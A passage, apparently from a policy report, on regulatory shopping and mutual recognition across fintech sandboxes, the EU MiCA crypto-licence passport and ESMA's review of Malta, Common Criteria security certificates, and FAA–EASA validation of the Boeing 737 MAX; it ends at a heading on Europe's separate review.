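These samples are small, and the researchers looked at three years on either side of entry. In the earlier study, the effect peaked in the third quarter after entry and faded within about two years, so an average over a longer period could easily hide it. Cornelli and colleagues published their study as *Regulatory Sandboxes and Fintech Funding* (2024), keeping the original estimates and adding evidence that sandbox firms survived longer and patented more.

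Cornelli and colleagues also found that the effect was strongest for small, young firms and weaker for firms whose chief executive had a background in financial law. Sandbox firms attracted more first-time and foreign investors, who would know the least about them. Cornelli and colleagues concluded that the sandbox both reduces regulatory costs and works as a stamp of approval.

If so, firms have a reason to avoid the most lenient regulator, because investors learn very little from an approval that any firm can get. But this only helps if investors can distinguish careful regulators from careless ones. Investors also care mainly about whether a firm will make money, and a regulator could be good at spotting profitable firms while missing risks to their customers.

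### Whether firms go where the sandbox is

Evidence that firms move for a sandbox is mostly anecdotal. BrightFi, which makes software for running bank accounts, moved to Phoenix in 2019 partly because of Arizona's sandbox, according to Pew Charitable Trusts' *Relaxed Rules Attract Entrepreneurs to State Sandboxes* (2021). It tested a banking app there on a small group that included its own employees. Its chief technology officer said the main benefit was meeting banks, regulators and non-profits. BrightFi later dropped its plan for an affordable bank and sold its technology to existing banks.

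American states' sandboxes attracted few companies, which suggests that not many firms were willing to move to join one. Pew Charitable Trusts found in 2021 that Arizona, Florida, Utah and Wyoming were accepting applications but had no companies enrolled. In *How Regulatory Sandbox Programs Can Promote Technological Innovation and Consumer Welfare*, Nabil (2022) counted 11 states with sandboxes of some kind, but only Arizona, Hawaii and West Virginia had admitted anyone to a fintech sandbox by November 2021. Those three states and a federal scheme had admitted a total of 31 companies, compared with 178 in the FCA's two sandboxes and 223 in the sandbox run by Hong Kong's central banking authority.

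Nabil, who supports sandboxes, notes that Arizona and Hawaii were more open to firms from other states, while Wyoming required a physical presence. Firms were more willing to apply to another state's sandbox when they didn't have to move. This fits Pollman's point that moving is burdensome because a firm must also accept everything else about its new location.

To attract firms, a sandbox also has to relax a rule that matters to them. Most of the states with fintech sandboxes already regulated banking lightly, so firms had little to gain by joining. But Hawaii's licensing rules had made it too expensive for cryptocurrency platforms to operate there. River Financial, a bitcoin trading company, did business in 35 states but joined only Hawaii's sandbox. It was entering a market that had been closed to it rather than using a lenient regulator to reach customers elsewhere.

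In 2025, 91% of the firms that applied to the FCA's sandbox or its related advice service were from the UK. Some of these may have foreign founders who set up a British company first, but the figure is not evidence that many firms look abroad for a sandbox.

Lithuania is a harder case to interpret. It opened a sandbox in 2018, and the number of licensed fintech companies, whether or not they had used the sandbox, rose from 87 to 113 during 2019. Emerging Europe's *Sandbox success cements Lithuania’s reputation as fintech hub* presents this growth as evidence that the sandbox worked. But many kinds of Lithuanian licence also let a firm sell across the EU, which may have mattered much more to a foreign firm than a supervised trial.

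### The case against sandboxes

Hilary Allen, a law professor at American University, thinks regulators should be wary of the whole sandbox model. In *Regulatory Sandboxes* (Georgetown Journal of International Law, 2025), she objects that studies of fundraising and patents show only what participating firms gain, not whether customers are better off or whether regulators do their jobs better.

She also doubts that regulators learn as much from sandboxes as they hope. Firms that already comply with the law, or claim it doesn't cover them, have no need to apply, so regulators see an unrepresentative group. They could learn a lot from informal conversations with start-ups, without relaxing any rules. Sandboxes also require substantial resources, which almost two-thirds of the regulators interviewed for a 2019 report by a UN office and a Cambridge research centre had significantly underestimated.

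Her more serious worry is that a regulator that chooses a firm and helps it along becomes its "cheerleader". She cites Douglas Sarro's study of crypto trading platforms in Canada. The platforms still could not comply with securities law when their time in the sandbox ended, and the regulators let the exemptions continue rather than enforce the law, which would in effect have shut the platforms down. By the time a sandbox ends, a firm has employees and customers who would suffer if it closed, so a temporary exemption can be hard to end.

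Allen argues that these problems get worse across borders. A regulator that wants "its" firms to succeed may be reluctant to share what it learns with regulators running similar trials. Common legal standards would make cross-border sandboxes more useful, but a jurisdiction that advertises itself as friendly to innovation would no longer stand out. If she is right, the regulators who compete hardest for firms have the least reason to agree on a standard. She relies more on regulators' incentives than on documented cases of regulators withholding test results, though GFIN's decision not to harmonise its members' rules is consistent with her argument.

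Hellmann and colleagues found that after a start-up entered the FCA's sandbox, more start-ups entered the same industry and raised more money. They suggest that rivals can copy a solution once a regulator has accepted it. For example, Britain's first regulated equity crowdfunding platform agreed with the FCA that investors could certify themselves through short online tutorials and quizzes. Later platforms could expect the FCA to accept the same method.

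This is a good answer to the complaint that sandboxes benefit only the chosen firms. It is less helpful on consumer protection, since an industry can grow quickly while its customers lose money. The FCA may also have accepted firms from industries that were about to grow anyway.

Regulators respond to concerns about consumers by citing the limits they put on tests. In Arizona, a payments company in the sandbox could serve at most 10,000 residents and handle no more than $2,500 per transaction or $25,000 per customer. Consumer fraud law still applied, as did the state's 36% cap on interest for small loans. These limits reduce the harm a bad product can do, but by 2021 neither the attorney general nor the firms had published information about the tests, so outsiders could not check whether customers had been harmed.

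### Fintech bridges

Many regulators have also signed bilateral agreements, often called "fintech bridges", to help firms from one country enter the other's market. Most include some mixture of referrals and information sharing. The law firm Clifford Chance keeps a list of these agreements.

| Agreement | Main terms |
|---|---|
| Australia and Ontario (2016) | Referrals, collaboration and information exchange |
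| Australia and China (2017) | Information on market trends and regulation |
| Australia and Dubai (2017) | Referrals and help in understanding each other's markets |
| Arizona and Taiwan (2018) | Referrals, information sharing and possible joint projects |
| US derivatives regulator and Singapore (2018) | Cooperation and information sharing |
| Eight Canadian provinces and Taiwan | Referrals and information sharing |

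Under a referral clause, one regulator introduces a firm to the other, which then helps the firm understand the local rules. The firm still needs whatever permission the second regulator requires, so a referral from a lenient home regulator doesn't give it access to the foreign market.

The information-sharing clauses are similarly modest. Taiwan and Arizona agreed to share information about their markets and about innovations in financial services, according to *Taiwan and Arizona regulators sign FinTech co-operation agreement* (Hamblin, 2018). This would not clearly oblige Taiwan to warn Arizona that a particular firm had failed a test. In their *Cooperation Arrangement* (2018), the CFTC and the Monetary Authority of Singapore express a "willingness to cooperate and share information", which is weaker than a duty to do so.

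Some agreements are also a way to compete for firms. In September 2018 a Taiwanese financial industry body and Britain's office in Taipei signed a memorandum offering British fintechs the same subsidies as local start-ups if they set up a base in Taipei's fintech centre, according to *Taiwan and UK sign MoU promoting bilateral FinTech cooperation* from Taiwan's Ministry of Foreign Affairs.

It is hard to tell how much firms use these bridges, because none of the signatories appears to have published how many firms it referred or how many of those entered the other market.

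### Arizona's offer of reciprocity

Arizona's sandbox law allowed something much closer to mutual recognition. Under the Arizona Revised Statutes' *Reporting requirements; monitoring; enforcement; agreements* (2018), the attorney general may sign agreements with state, federal or foreign regulators that let Arizona's participants operate in other jurisdictions. These agreements can also let firms authorised elsewhere count as participants in Arizona. If Arizona and Utah signed one, a firm that Utah had admitted could test in Arizona without a second full review. Mark Brnovich, then Arizona's attorney general, hoped companies would be able to "passport" into other jurisdictions, according to Manatt's *Regulators Embrace Innovation*.

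Other states copied the idea. RealClearPolicy's *States Can Attract More Entrepreneurs by Sharing Sandboxes* (2022) reported that seven of the 11 states with sandboxes allowed reciprocity, which it called "arguably the most important provision" in sandbox legislation.

No firm appears to have used it. Pew Charitable Trusts found in 2021 that companies still had to apply separately to each state, and Nabil was still urging states to sign reciprocity agreements in August 2022. The Arizona attorney general's office promises on its website to announce any agreements between sandboxes but lists none. Arizona did sign cooperation agreements with Taiwan in 2018 and Poland in 2019, but the Global Entrepreneurship Network's *Arizona's fintech sandbox* describes simultaneous testing in Arizona and Taiwan only as a hope.

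The states' other rules made recognition difficult. Utah required sandbox firms to serve only its own residents, and Wyoming wanted them to have a physical presence there. No state could waive federal law, which contains most of the burdensome financial rules. A start-up could often reach customers across the country more easily by working with a licensed bank.

The sandboxes also had very few firms for other states to recognise. Arizona had admitted 13 by March 2022, and Allen found one current participant and 13 former ones in April 2025. Andrew Lorentz, a lawyer who advises fintechs, told Pew Charitable Trusts that state sandboxes would need to "string together a number of states" to be really useful. Recognition might have attracted more firms, but states had little reason to negotiate it while the sandboxes were nearly empty.

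## Crypto licences in the European Union: one approval valid in every member state

Firms actually use the European Union's passport for crypto licences, unlike Arizona's offer of reciprocity. The Markets in Crypto-Assets Regulation (MiCA) created the passport, which comes close to requiring only one approval for the whole bloc.

The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2023/1114* (2023) also sets uniform requirements for crypto firms across the EU, which have applied since 30 December 2024. Complaints about the regime suggest that a common standard is not enough to stop firms from shopping for a lenient regulator.

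### How a licence becomes a passport

A crypto firm applies to the regulator of the country where it has its registered office. A small German broker has little choice about where that is, but an exchange from Asia or the United States can set up its European subsidiary in any member state.

The European Securities and Markets Authority (ESMA), the EU body that coordinates national securities regulators, publishes the text of the regulation. Under *Article 63 Assessment of the application for authorisation*, the national regulator must acknowledge an application within five working days and check that nothing is missing within 25 working days of receiving it. Once the application is complete, the regulator has 40 working days to decide. The licence names the services the firm may offer, so permission to store customers' coins doesn't include permission to run an exchange.

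A firm that wants to sell abroad must notify its home regulator. Springlex's copy of *Article 65 Cross-border provision of crypto-asset services* (2023) lists what the notice contains: the countries, the services, the starting date and any business the firm does outside MiCA. The home regulator forwards this to the host countries, and the firm can start within about two weeks. The host countries don't review the application again and, according to ESMA's *Article 59 Authorisation*, can't require a local office. A firm licensed in Malta could therefore be serving customers in Paris about two weeks after giving notice, without employing anyone in France.

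The home regulator remains responsible for the licence. It must withdraw the licence if, for example, the firm lied in its application, or no longer meets the conditions and ignores an order to fix this, as Springlex's *Article 64 Withdrawal of authorisation of a crypto-asset service provider* (2023) sets out. A host regulator that suspects a firm of breaking the rules is expected to raise this with the home regulator and ESMA first. If the problem continues, the host can take precautionary measures to protect local investors, possibly including stopping the firm from operating there. But the regulation gives the host no general right to reject a licence on the grounds that the home regulator reviewed the application too quickly.

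This arrangement gives small countries an incentive to license risky platforms, because most of the losses from a collapse would fall abroad. Malta has about 570,000 inhabitants, or 0.13% of the population of the 30 countries where the passport works (the EU plus Iceland, Liechtenstein and Norway). If a platform licensed in Malta had customers spread evenly across those countries and collapsed, Maltese customers would bear about the same share of the losses, but Malta would have collected all the licence fees and probably most of the local jobs. If Germany had licensed the platform, about 18% of the losses would fall at home.

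### ESMA's review of a Maltese licence

On 27 January 2025, four weeks after the new rules took effect, Malta licensed two large exchanges, OKX and Crypto.com. These were the first licences of their kind, according to CoinGeek's *EU regulatory review criticizes Malta MiCA licensing process*. Other regulators wondered how one of the smallest countries in the EU could check such firms so quickly.

In April 2025 ESMA's board decided to review how the Malta Financial Services Authority (MFSA) had licensed one crypto firm and supervised it in the early months. ESMA never named the firm. The reviewers came from ESMA, the European Banking Authority and national regulators, and ESMA published a summary of their findings on 10 July. BusinessNow.mt, a Maltese business site, reported three grades.

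| What the reviewers examined | Grade |
|---|---|
| Supervisory set-up and resources | Fully meets expectations |
| Supervision and use of powers | Largely meets expectations |
| Authorisation of the firm | Partially meets expectations |

The MFSA granted the licence while several "material issues" were still open. They concerned the firm's plans to grow and take on new clients, conflicts of interest, governance, computer systems and controls against money laundering. These are central to whether an exchange is safe to use.

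The reviewers wrote that it was unclear why the MFSA had not used the authorisation process to make the firm fix key deficiencies, according to Agence Europe's *ESMA identifies where Maltese regulator failed in issuing authorisation*. Their criticism is reasonable, because a regulator has the most influence over a firm just before approving it. An applicant that needs a licence to operate will usually make the changes a regulator asks for. Once the firm has customers in 30 countries, the regulator has to threaten to take something away to get the same changes.

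The top grade for resources makes the low grade for authorisation more worrying, because Malta could have fixed a shortage of experts by hiring. The reviewers found enough skilled staff and blamed the pace of the process, so the MFSA could have been more thorough than it was. It may have wanted to attract firms, or it may have expected to fix the problems afterwards. In its response to the review, MFSA (2025) said that it "places strong emphasis on remedial interventions", and the reviewers found its supervision after licensing mostly adequate.

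However, the review covered only one file at one regulator. ESMA didn't compare it with licences that Germany or the Netherlands granted at the same time, so we can't tell from the review whether Malta was more lenient than other member states. The review does show that a common rulebook didn't stop a well-staffed regulator from approving a firm too early.

Malta's MFSA welcomed the review, stressed its seven years of experience with crypto firms and said it had "built efficiency into the processing of authorisations". Its head of supervision, Christopher Buttigieg, told BusinessNow.mt that the authority had given itself until the end of September 2025 to carry out all the recommendations. Its internal auditors were to confirm that it had done so.

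Buttigieg added that the changes would make Malta stronger "both in attracting companies and in carrying out day-to-day supervision". Supervisors rarely state these two aims together so plainly. They needn't conflict, since a serious firm may prefer a regulator with a good reputation. But the MFSA's chief executive, Kenneth Farrugia, also hoped the review would give "further confidence to those considering licensing in Malta", which was optimistic because the review had criticised the MFSA's licensing.

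The firm probably lost little. Nathan Catania, a partner at the consultancy XReg, did not expect Malta to revoke or reassess any licence because of the report, according to Cointelegraph's *Malta’s MiCA licensing comes under scrutiny from EU regulator* (2025).

### What the licence counts show

By July 2025, regulators had granted 39 licences to crypto service firms, according to CoinGeek, which cited a count by Patrick Hansen of the stablecoin company Circle. The table compares his figures with population, a crude measure of market size.

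| Country | Licences | Share of licences | Population (millions) | Licences per million people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Germany | 12 | 31% | 84 | 0.14 |
| Netherlands | 11 | 28% | 18 | 0.61 |
| Malta | 5 | 13% | 0.57 | 8.7 |
| The other 27 countries | 11 | 28% | 354 | 0.03 |

Malta had about 60 times as many licences per person as Germany. The ratio is still nearly 50 if we use the MFSA's own register, which listed four firms on 10 July.

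This mostly shows that the passport works. A firm with one licence can sell in 30 countries, so the size of its home market should hardly affect where it applies. We'd expect firms to cluster somewhere even if every regulator were equally strict. An honest exchange might choose Malta for several reasons. English is an official language, foreign shareholders can reclaim much of the corporate tax, and the country has had its own crypto law since 2018. The MFSA's staff also grew from 230 in 2018 to 550 in 2025.

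Hogan Lovells' *MICA CASP authorisations* explains that existing firms could keep operating under their old national rules for up to 18 months, and that member states could shorten that period. The Netherlands gave them only six months, so Dutch firms had to hurry. Many firms elsewhere were still waiting, so a count from July 2025 covers only the firms that moved early.

Malta's earlier record doesn't suggest a regulator that approves everybody. According to Buttigieg, more than 180 crypto companies were registered in Malta before it began licensing them under its own law, and only 13 received a licence. He didn't say how many of the others the MFSA refused and how many simply left. Those licences also gave no access to the rest of the EU, so Malta had less to gain from approving companies easily than it has under MiCA.

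Counting licences also gives a small broker the same weight as a global exchange. According to ESMA, the ten largest platforms handle about 90% of crypto trading. Malta's register included three large platforms, OKX, Crypto.com and Bitpanda, as well as the smaller ZBX. Approving one large platform can matter more to European customers than approving ten local brokers, so the number of customers behind each licence would be more informative than the number of licences.

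As with GFIN's applicants, evidence is missing on what happened to firms after a refusal. If Germany refused a firm and Malta accepted it a month later with the same problems unsolved, that would be strong evidence of regulatory shopping. The regulators who complain most about shopping haven't published such a case.

### The demand for a central supervisor

In September 2025 the French, Austrian and Italian market regulators (AMF, FMA and Consob) asked the EU to put the largest crypto firms under ESMA's direct supervision. ESMA would license these firms, supervise them and impose penalties, under a system modelled on the eurozone's supervision of big banks. Their paper, *European Crypto-Asset Markets’ Framework*, calls the use of the passport from a single country "legitimate in itself", but argues that it encourages regulators to compete and that efforts to make national regulators act alike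 had quickly reached their limits.

Two of their complaints concern gaps that a stricter home regulator could not close alone. Some global exchanges get a European licence only for a broker, which passes customers' orders to a trading platform outside the EU. Even if the home regulator examines the broker carefully, it may see little of what happens on the platform, where most of the risk may be. The three regulators wanted brokers to use only platforms regulated under MiCA or equivalent rules.

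The other complaint is about cybersecurity. A 2019 French law had allowed the country's market regulator, the AMF, to demand an independent security audit before it approved a crypto firm. But the European Commission considered that MiCA did not let regulators require a cybersecurity certificate at that stage, so the common rulebook prevented the AMF from keeping its stricter requirement. The three regulators therefore asked the EU to make such an audit compulsory everywhere.

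They also warned that if the system stayed as it was, host regulators "could be forced to resort to the precautionary measures" in MiCA, according to the FMA's *The French, Austrian and Italian markets authorities call for a stronger European*. The AMF's president, Marie-Anne Barbat-Layani, told Reuters in an interview that appeared in The Standard's *France threatens to block crypto licence passporting in EU regulatory fight* that platforms were "doing their regulatory shopping all over Europe" in search of "a weak link", and that France might refuse to accept a passport. She compared this to an "atomic weapon" and admitted that it would be legally very complex. She gave no examples of firms that had shopped around.

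The comparison is apt because the threat would be damaging to carry out, which makes it not very credible. If France blocked one Maltese licence, it would protect French customers from one firm, but other countries could then start blocking French licences, and firms would again have to ask 30 regulators for permission to operate. PYMNTS reported that Barbat-Layani repeated the threat in 2026 but said that using it would amount to a "serious collective failure". There is no public sign that France has carried it out.

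### The case for national regulators

Malta and other financial centres have respectable reasons to want to keep their powers, the strongest of which is their expertise. Malta has supervised crypto firms since 2018 under a law similar to MiCA, and ESMA's reviewers praised Malta's supervisory staff. ESMA would have to build up comparable experience or hire experienced staff away from the national regulators.

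A start-up with no income can't wait a year for a licence, and a regulator that already knows the industry may need less time to understand an application. Malta had also encouraged firms to prepare before MiCA took effect, so the MFSA may have been looking at its first applicants for longer than four weeks. These points only partly justify Malta's speed, because the reviewers found that the MFSA had saved time partly by leaving important questions open.

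Proximity is harder to assess. National supervisors can visit a firm's office, speak to its managers often and work with the local police. The MFSA reported more than 200 inspections and 134 enforcement actions for 2024 across all the financial firms it supervises. In April 2025 Malta's anti-money-laundering authority fined OKX's European company $1.2 million for violations dating back to 2023. The fine shows that Maltese authorities will penalise a firm they have attracted, though it came about three months after the MFSA gave that firm access to the whole EU.

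Closeness to a firm can also make a regulator more sympathetic to it, as Allen argued about sandboxes. A global exchange may have only a small part of its business in the country that licenses it, in which case the local supervisor isn't especially close to its main operations.

Some governments were also protecting an industry. The Commission's plans for supervision covered stock exchanges and other financial firms as well as crypto, and posed some risk to Luxembourg's financial centre, according to Tageblatt's *Risiko scheint einstweilen gebannt* (2026). Protecting that centre is a legitimate national interest, but it has little to do with whether customers in other countries are safe.

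Under the passport, only one regulator examines each firm before it can sell across Europe, so there is no second opinion to lose by making ESMA the single supervisor. Firms already aren't checked by several regulators who might make different mistakes.

### The proposal to move powers to ESMA

In December 2025 the Commission proposed that ESMA supervise all crypto service firms, as part of a larger package on financial markets. The member states' finance ministers agreed on a narrower version on 9 October 2026. According to The Brussels Times' *EU targets financial overhaul to unify markets and reshape savings into investment* (2026), only the most significant cross-border firms would move to ESMA's supervision immediately, and national regulators would keep the rest.

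Mulder (2026), in *EU Friday*, a newsletter from a Brussels public-affairs firm, estimates that ten to fifteen crypto firms would move. Trading is so concentrated that even this small group could include most of the business. A new executive board, with a chair and five independent members, would take the decisions. Mulder, who wanted a stronger agreement, describes the result as one supervisor with "twenty-seven handbrakes", because the national regulators, who sit on a separate board, could pause most of those decisions.

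Luxembourg supported the compromise, as Tageblatt's *Kapitalmarktunion* (2026) reported. Belgium was the only country to abstain, because it wanted to keep supervising Euroclear, the Brussels company that holds frozen Russian assets. Its reason for abstaining was unrelated to crypto.

Under the ministers' version, new firms could still shop for their first regulator. MiCA currently calls a crypto firm significant if it averages 15 million active users in the EU over a year. If the final law uses a similar threshold, a new firm would come under ESMA's supervision only after growing. Yet rapid growth was one of the risks that Malta had failed to assess properly.

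The European Central Bank took the Commission's side in its financial stability review of 18 November 2026. It wants ESMA to license, supervise and sanction every crypto firm, as *El BCE quiere que la ESMA supervise el cripto europeo bajo MiCA* (Maldonado, 2026) also reported. The bank would still treat some firms as significant and hold them to stricter financial requirements. CryptoDesk's *La BCE veut placer les grandes plateformes crypto sous la supervision* (2026) explains that the bank considers the user threshold too narrow, because a platform with fewer users may hold a lot of money or trade in very large volumes. The bank would also count a firm's size, its cross-border business and its group's activities.

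The bank's opinion isn't binding. The final law depends on both the European Parliament and the member states. In early December 2026, national regulators were still issuing all the licences.

### Which tools changed a regulator's behaviour

Peer review has the best record so far. ESMA published the results of its Malta review three months after deciding to conduct it, and Malta responded with a list of changes and a date for making them. Public criticism from fellow regulators seems to matter to a regulator whose business depends on being trusted abroad. But the response shows only that Malta promised changes, and an internal audit is a weak way to check that the MFSA made them. The review also came after the firm had its licence. To protect customers who sign up in the first months, ESMA would need to check files, or a random sample of them, before approval.

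An effect of common guidance is harder to find. In July 2024, half a year before Malta's first approvals, ESMA had published an opinion on applying MiCA consistently. After the review it gave all national regulators more specific advice, as Hogan Lovells describes, such as to examine how fast an applicant expects to grow and whether it can block malicious transactions during a hack. This advice is useful to a regulator that wants to be careful, but a regulator in a hurry can still decide that a problem can wait until after approval.

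France's threat to refuse passports drew a lot of attention, but there is no clear case of a home regulator tightening its review because of it. The threat may have added to the pressure for central supervision, though ESMA had already suggested direct supervision of large crypto firms in 2024, and the Commission had taken up the idea in March 2025, six months before France's warning.

Only central supervision, of all these tools, would remove the choice of regulator for the firms it covers. It hasn't begun for crypto firms, so we can only guess how it would affect national regulators. A regulator that expects to lose its biggest firms to ESMA has less reason to attract them with a quick licence, but it may also want to approve as many as possible while it still can.

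## Software security certificates and the Boeing 737 MAX: relying on another country's tests

An EU country has to accept a crypto licence from another member state almost as it stands. Governments that rely on foreign tests of security products and aircraft have kept more power to reject the results. These two testing arrangements are decades old, so we can see what governments will accept from a foreign tester and what makes them stop accepting it.

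### How a product earns a security certificate

Common Criteria is an international standard for testing the security of products such as firewalls, smart cards and disk-encryption software. More than 30 countries have signed the Common Criteria Recognition Arrangement, under which they accept one another's certificates within limits.

The developer chooses a laboratory, usually a private company, and pays it to test the product. A national body licenses the laboratory, checks its work and issues the certificate. *US NIAP Overview* (Rolf, 2025) describes the American version, in which a commercial laboratory analyses and tests the product, and the National Information Assurance Partnership, the government body that Rolf directs, oversees and reviews the evaluation.

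A developer can often choose the country too. A Korean manufacturer might go to a Dutch laboratory because it is cheaper, has a shorter queue or has tested many similar products. The manufacturer also has to consider its customers, since a government can recognise a foreign certificate and still prefer to buy products that meet its own requirements.

Some members issue certificates and others only accept them. Common Criteria's *Members of the CCRA* lists Australia and Canada among the issuers. Belgium and Jordan joined in December 2024, and Cyprus joined as an accepting member in August 2025, according to Common Criteria's *News and Events*. An accepting member benefits from tested products without building a testing industry, and a similar arrangement for AI would appeal to countries that have no AI institute.

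Members check one another's certifiers but don't retest the products. Before a country can issue recognised certificates, experts from other members watch its certifier carry out a real certification, and they repeat such assessments every few years. These visits should expose a certifier with poor procedures, but are less likely to expose a laboratory that was lenient with one paying customer.

### Why members narrowed recognition in 2014

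Common Criteria's seven assurance levels, EAL1 to EAL7, measure how thoroughly a laboratory examined a product, not how secure the product is. At EAL2 the laboratory works mainly from design documents and tests, and looks for fairly easy attacks. At EAL4 it also studies source code, and much more depends on the evaluators' skill and judgement.

Until 2014, members recognised certificates up to EAL4, even though two laboratories could do rather different work for the same level. In September 2012 the committee that runs the arrangement agreed on a remedy. Common Criteria's *CCRA Vision Statement* records that every nation supported shared product profiles to get "repeatable, comparable, effective evaluation results". Two nations objected to limiting recognition to EAL2 for products without such a profile.

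Members adopted the limit anyway, in the arrangement they ratified in September 2014. They recognise a certificate if the product follows a shared profile or if the evaluation goes no higher than EAL2, according to *Recognition of CC (Common Criteria) certificates in the context of the CCRA* by BSI, Germany's cybersecurity agency. They also recognise checks on how a developer fixes flaws. A certificate at EAL3 or above without a shared profile still counts abroad, but only as EAL2, according to Common Criteria's *Certified Products*.

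A shared profile lists the security requirements for one type of product and the tests for each requirement. Companies, laboratories and governments write these profiles together and keep revising them. In late 2025, for example, the group responsible for disk encryption asked for public comments on changes to individual tests. When the tests are this specific, a laboratory in Canada and one in Japan should get the same result, and a developer has less to gain by choosing between them.

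The EAL2 limit is a cruder way to reduce what developers gain by shopping for a lax laboratory. If a lax laboratory gives a product an EAL4 certificate it doesn't deserve, other countries treat it as EAL2, so the developer gets only part of the undeserved credit abroad. But other countries also treat a careful EAL4 evaluation as EAL2, so those with skilled laboratories had the most to lose from the limit.

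Members of a smaller European group, SOG-IS, continued to accept one another's certificates at higher levels, up to EAL4 for products in general and above that for smart cards and some other hardware. Smart-card evaluators in a few countries had worked together for years and shared a catalogue of known attacks, so they had better grounds for trusting each other's judgement. The EU has since moved most of this work into a common scheme, EUCC, which began operating in February 2025.

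### Whether developers shop between schemes

sec-certs' *Common Criteria*, a searchable collection of nearly 7,000 certification records, shows how much national schemes differ. On 1 June 2026 France certified passport software for a smart card at EAL4+, with five years of validity. On the same day the United States certified the operating system of a Juniper network switch at EAL1, with two years.

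The American scheme tests products against detailed profiles, so a low EAL can go with demanding tests of particular features and doesn't prove that America is lenient. France has a large smart-card industry, and a French manufacturer that goes to a French laboratory isn't necessarily shopping for an easier test.

There is no well-documented case of a developer that failed in one country and then got a certificate for the same product in another. Such cases would be hard to spot, because a developer that expects to fail can withdraw before anybody publishes a result. Developers pay for the tests and choose the laboratory, so they have an incentive to shop for a lenient one. We would need records of refusals and withdrawals to know how often they do, as with GFIN's applicants and Malta's crypto firms.

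### How America and Europe approve each other's aircraft

Aircraft manufacturers have much less choice of regulator. The country with authority over an aircraft's designer also certifies the aircraft, so Boeing has to go to the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) and Airbus to the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA). The other agency then "validates" the approval for its own market. Boeing can't ask a more lenient country to certify a new airliner unless it moves its design organisation there.

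FAA and EASA's *Technical Implementation Procedures for Airworthiness and Environmental Certification* sets out the process. The current revision took effect in November 2023, and an amendment followed in June 2025, according to FAA's *US-EU Safety Agreement*. The procedures provide for three degrees of reliance.

| Procedure | Examples | What the importing agency does |
|---|---|---|
| Acceptance | Minor design changes, most repairs | Nothing, because the home approval is enough |
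| Streamlined validation | Larger changes that raise no new issues but need a new certificate | Issues its own certificate within 15 or 20 working days, without a technical review |
| Technical validation | New airliners, new technology, changes that affect listed safety topics | May review the items that triggered this procedure, then issues its own certificate |

The home agency decides which procedure applies. If the importing agency disagrees, it can mark the case for a later audit but must still follow the home agency's decision. The auditors' findings can't be used to question an already issued certificate on safety matters unless they reveal an unsafe condition. The agencies also record how many hours they spend on technical validation, with the stated aim of reducing the importing agency's involvement.

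This is sensible when both agencies are competent, since repeating every test on every aircraft would waste the time of scarce engineers. But the importing agency then depends on the home agency to point out what deserves a closer look.

The importing agency depends on the manufacturer as well. The FAA lets approved Boeing employees make many certification decisions on its behalf, and EASA recognises this system as part of the agreement. When EASA accepts an FAA finding, it may be accepting the judgement of a Boeing employee.

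### How the 737 MAX passed review at home

In 2011 Boeing decided to fit larger, more efficient engines to the 737, which first flew in 1967. To meet the rules on how an aircraft handles as it approaches a stall, Boeing added software to the new model, the 737 MAX. This software, the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), could push the nose down automatically by moving the horizontal stabiliser on the tail. It relied on a single sensor that measured the angle between the wing and the oncoming air. If that sensor gave a false reading, MCAS could push the nose down repeatedly.

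After two crashes, the FAA asked the Joint Authorities Technical Review, a panel from its own staff, NASA and nine foreign aviation authorities, to examine the 737 MAX's certification. The panel's *Boeing 737 MAX Flight Control System* (2019) describes how MCAS changed during development. Boeing first designed it for high-speed turns, then modified it to act at low speed, and it went from "relatively benign" to much more aggressive. Boeing did not consistently update the safety analyses and other certification documents to match.

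The FAA office that oversaw Boeing had delegated a large share of the approvals to Boeing's own staff. It had too few specialists, and some of its engineers had little experience with key parts of the design. The panel concluded that the FAA knew too little about MCAS to judge independently whether Boeing's work on it was adequate. There were also signs of undue pressure on the Boeing employees who acted for the FAA.

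Other decisions made the problem harder to see. The description of MCAS was removed from the draft manual for pilots, so the FAA board that assessed pilot training was not fully aware of the system. Indonesian investigators later found that Boeing had rated an unintended activation of MCAS as a "major" failure instead of a hazardous or catastrophic one, which allowed a less rigorous analysis.

The panel did not object to delegation in principle. Most aviation authorities delegate, partly because manufacturers employ many of the people who understand new aircraft best. But delegation works only if the regulator knows enough to notice when the manufacturer is wrong, and the FAA lacked that knowledge in this case.

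### Why Europe missed it too

EASA validated the first 737 MAX in March 2017, the same month the FAA certified it. EASA's *Boeing 737 MAX Return to Service Report* (2021) explains that nobody had adequately drawn the agency's attention to MCAS as a new or critical function. The agency had concentrated on the new features it knew about, such as the engines, cockpit displays and electronically controlled wing spoilers.

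Two approvals therefore gave much less protection than two independent tests. If two reviewers each miss 20% of dangerous flaws independently, 4% of those flaws get past both. If the second reviewer looks only at what the first one flags, it also misses every flaw the first overlooked, so 20% get past both.

However, better disclosure would not have solved everything, because a host regulator can examine a topic it knows is important and still miss the problem. Before the crashes, EASA had looked at the wiring rules and at how pilots would handle unreliable airspeed readings. Only afterwards did it find that the wiring of the stabiliser controls broke the separation rules and that the airspeed procedure gave pilots too much to do.

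In September 2017 the two agencies agreed to rely on each other even more. FAA (2017) announced that the next revision of the procedures would let them accept more approvals without any technical involvement by the importing agency. This suggests that neither agency saw too much trust as a pressing problem. The agreement can't explain why EASA missed MCAS, because EASA had already validated the MAX under the older procedures.

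### How the groundings spread

EASA's report gives the sequence of events after the first crash.

| Date | What happened |
|---|---|
| 29 October 2018 | A Lion Air 737 MAX crashes in Indonesia, killing 189 people |
| 7 November 2018 | The FAA orders changes to the flight manual, and EASA endorses the order the same day |
| 10 March 2019 | An Ethiopian Airlines 737 MAX crashes, killing 157 people |
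| 11 March 2019 | The FAA tells other countries that it is reviewing planned changes to MCAS, while China grounds the aircraft |
| 12 March 2019 | EASA suspends all flights in Europe, including those by foreign airlines |
| 13 March 2019 | Canada bans the aircraft from its airspace, and the FAA grounds it in the United States |

EASA followed the FAA, the aircraft's home regulator, after the first crash, but after the second it grounded the aircraft a day before the FAA did. It didn't need American permission because validating the FAA's certification had never taken away its power over flights in Europe.

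The FAA, Boeing's home regulator, was the last of these four to act, although it had the closest access to the company. That access may have made it more confident in the planned fix. The FAA also had more to lose by admitting a mistake, because it had issued the original certification.

### Europe's separate review

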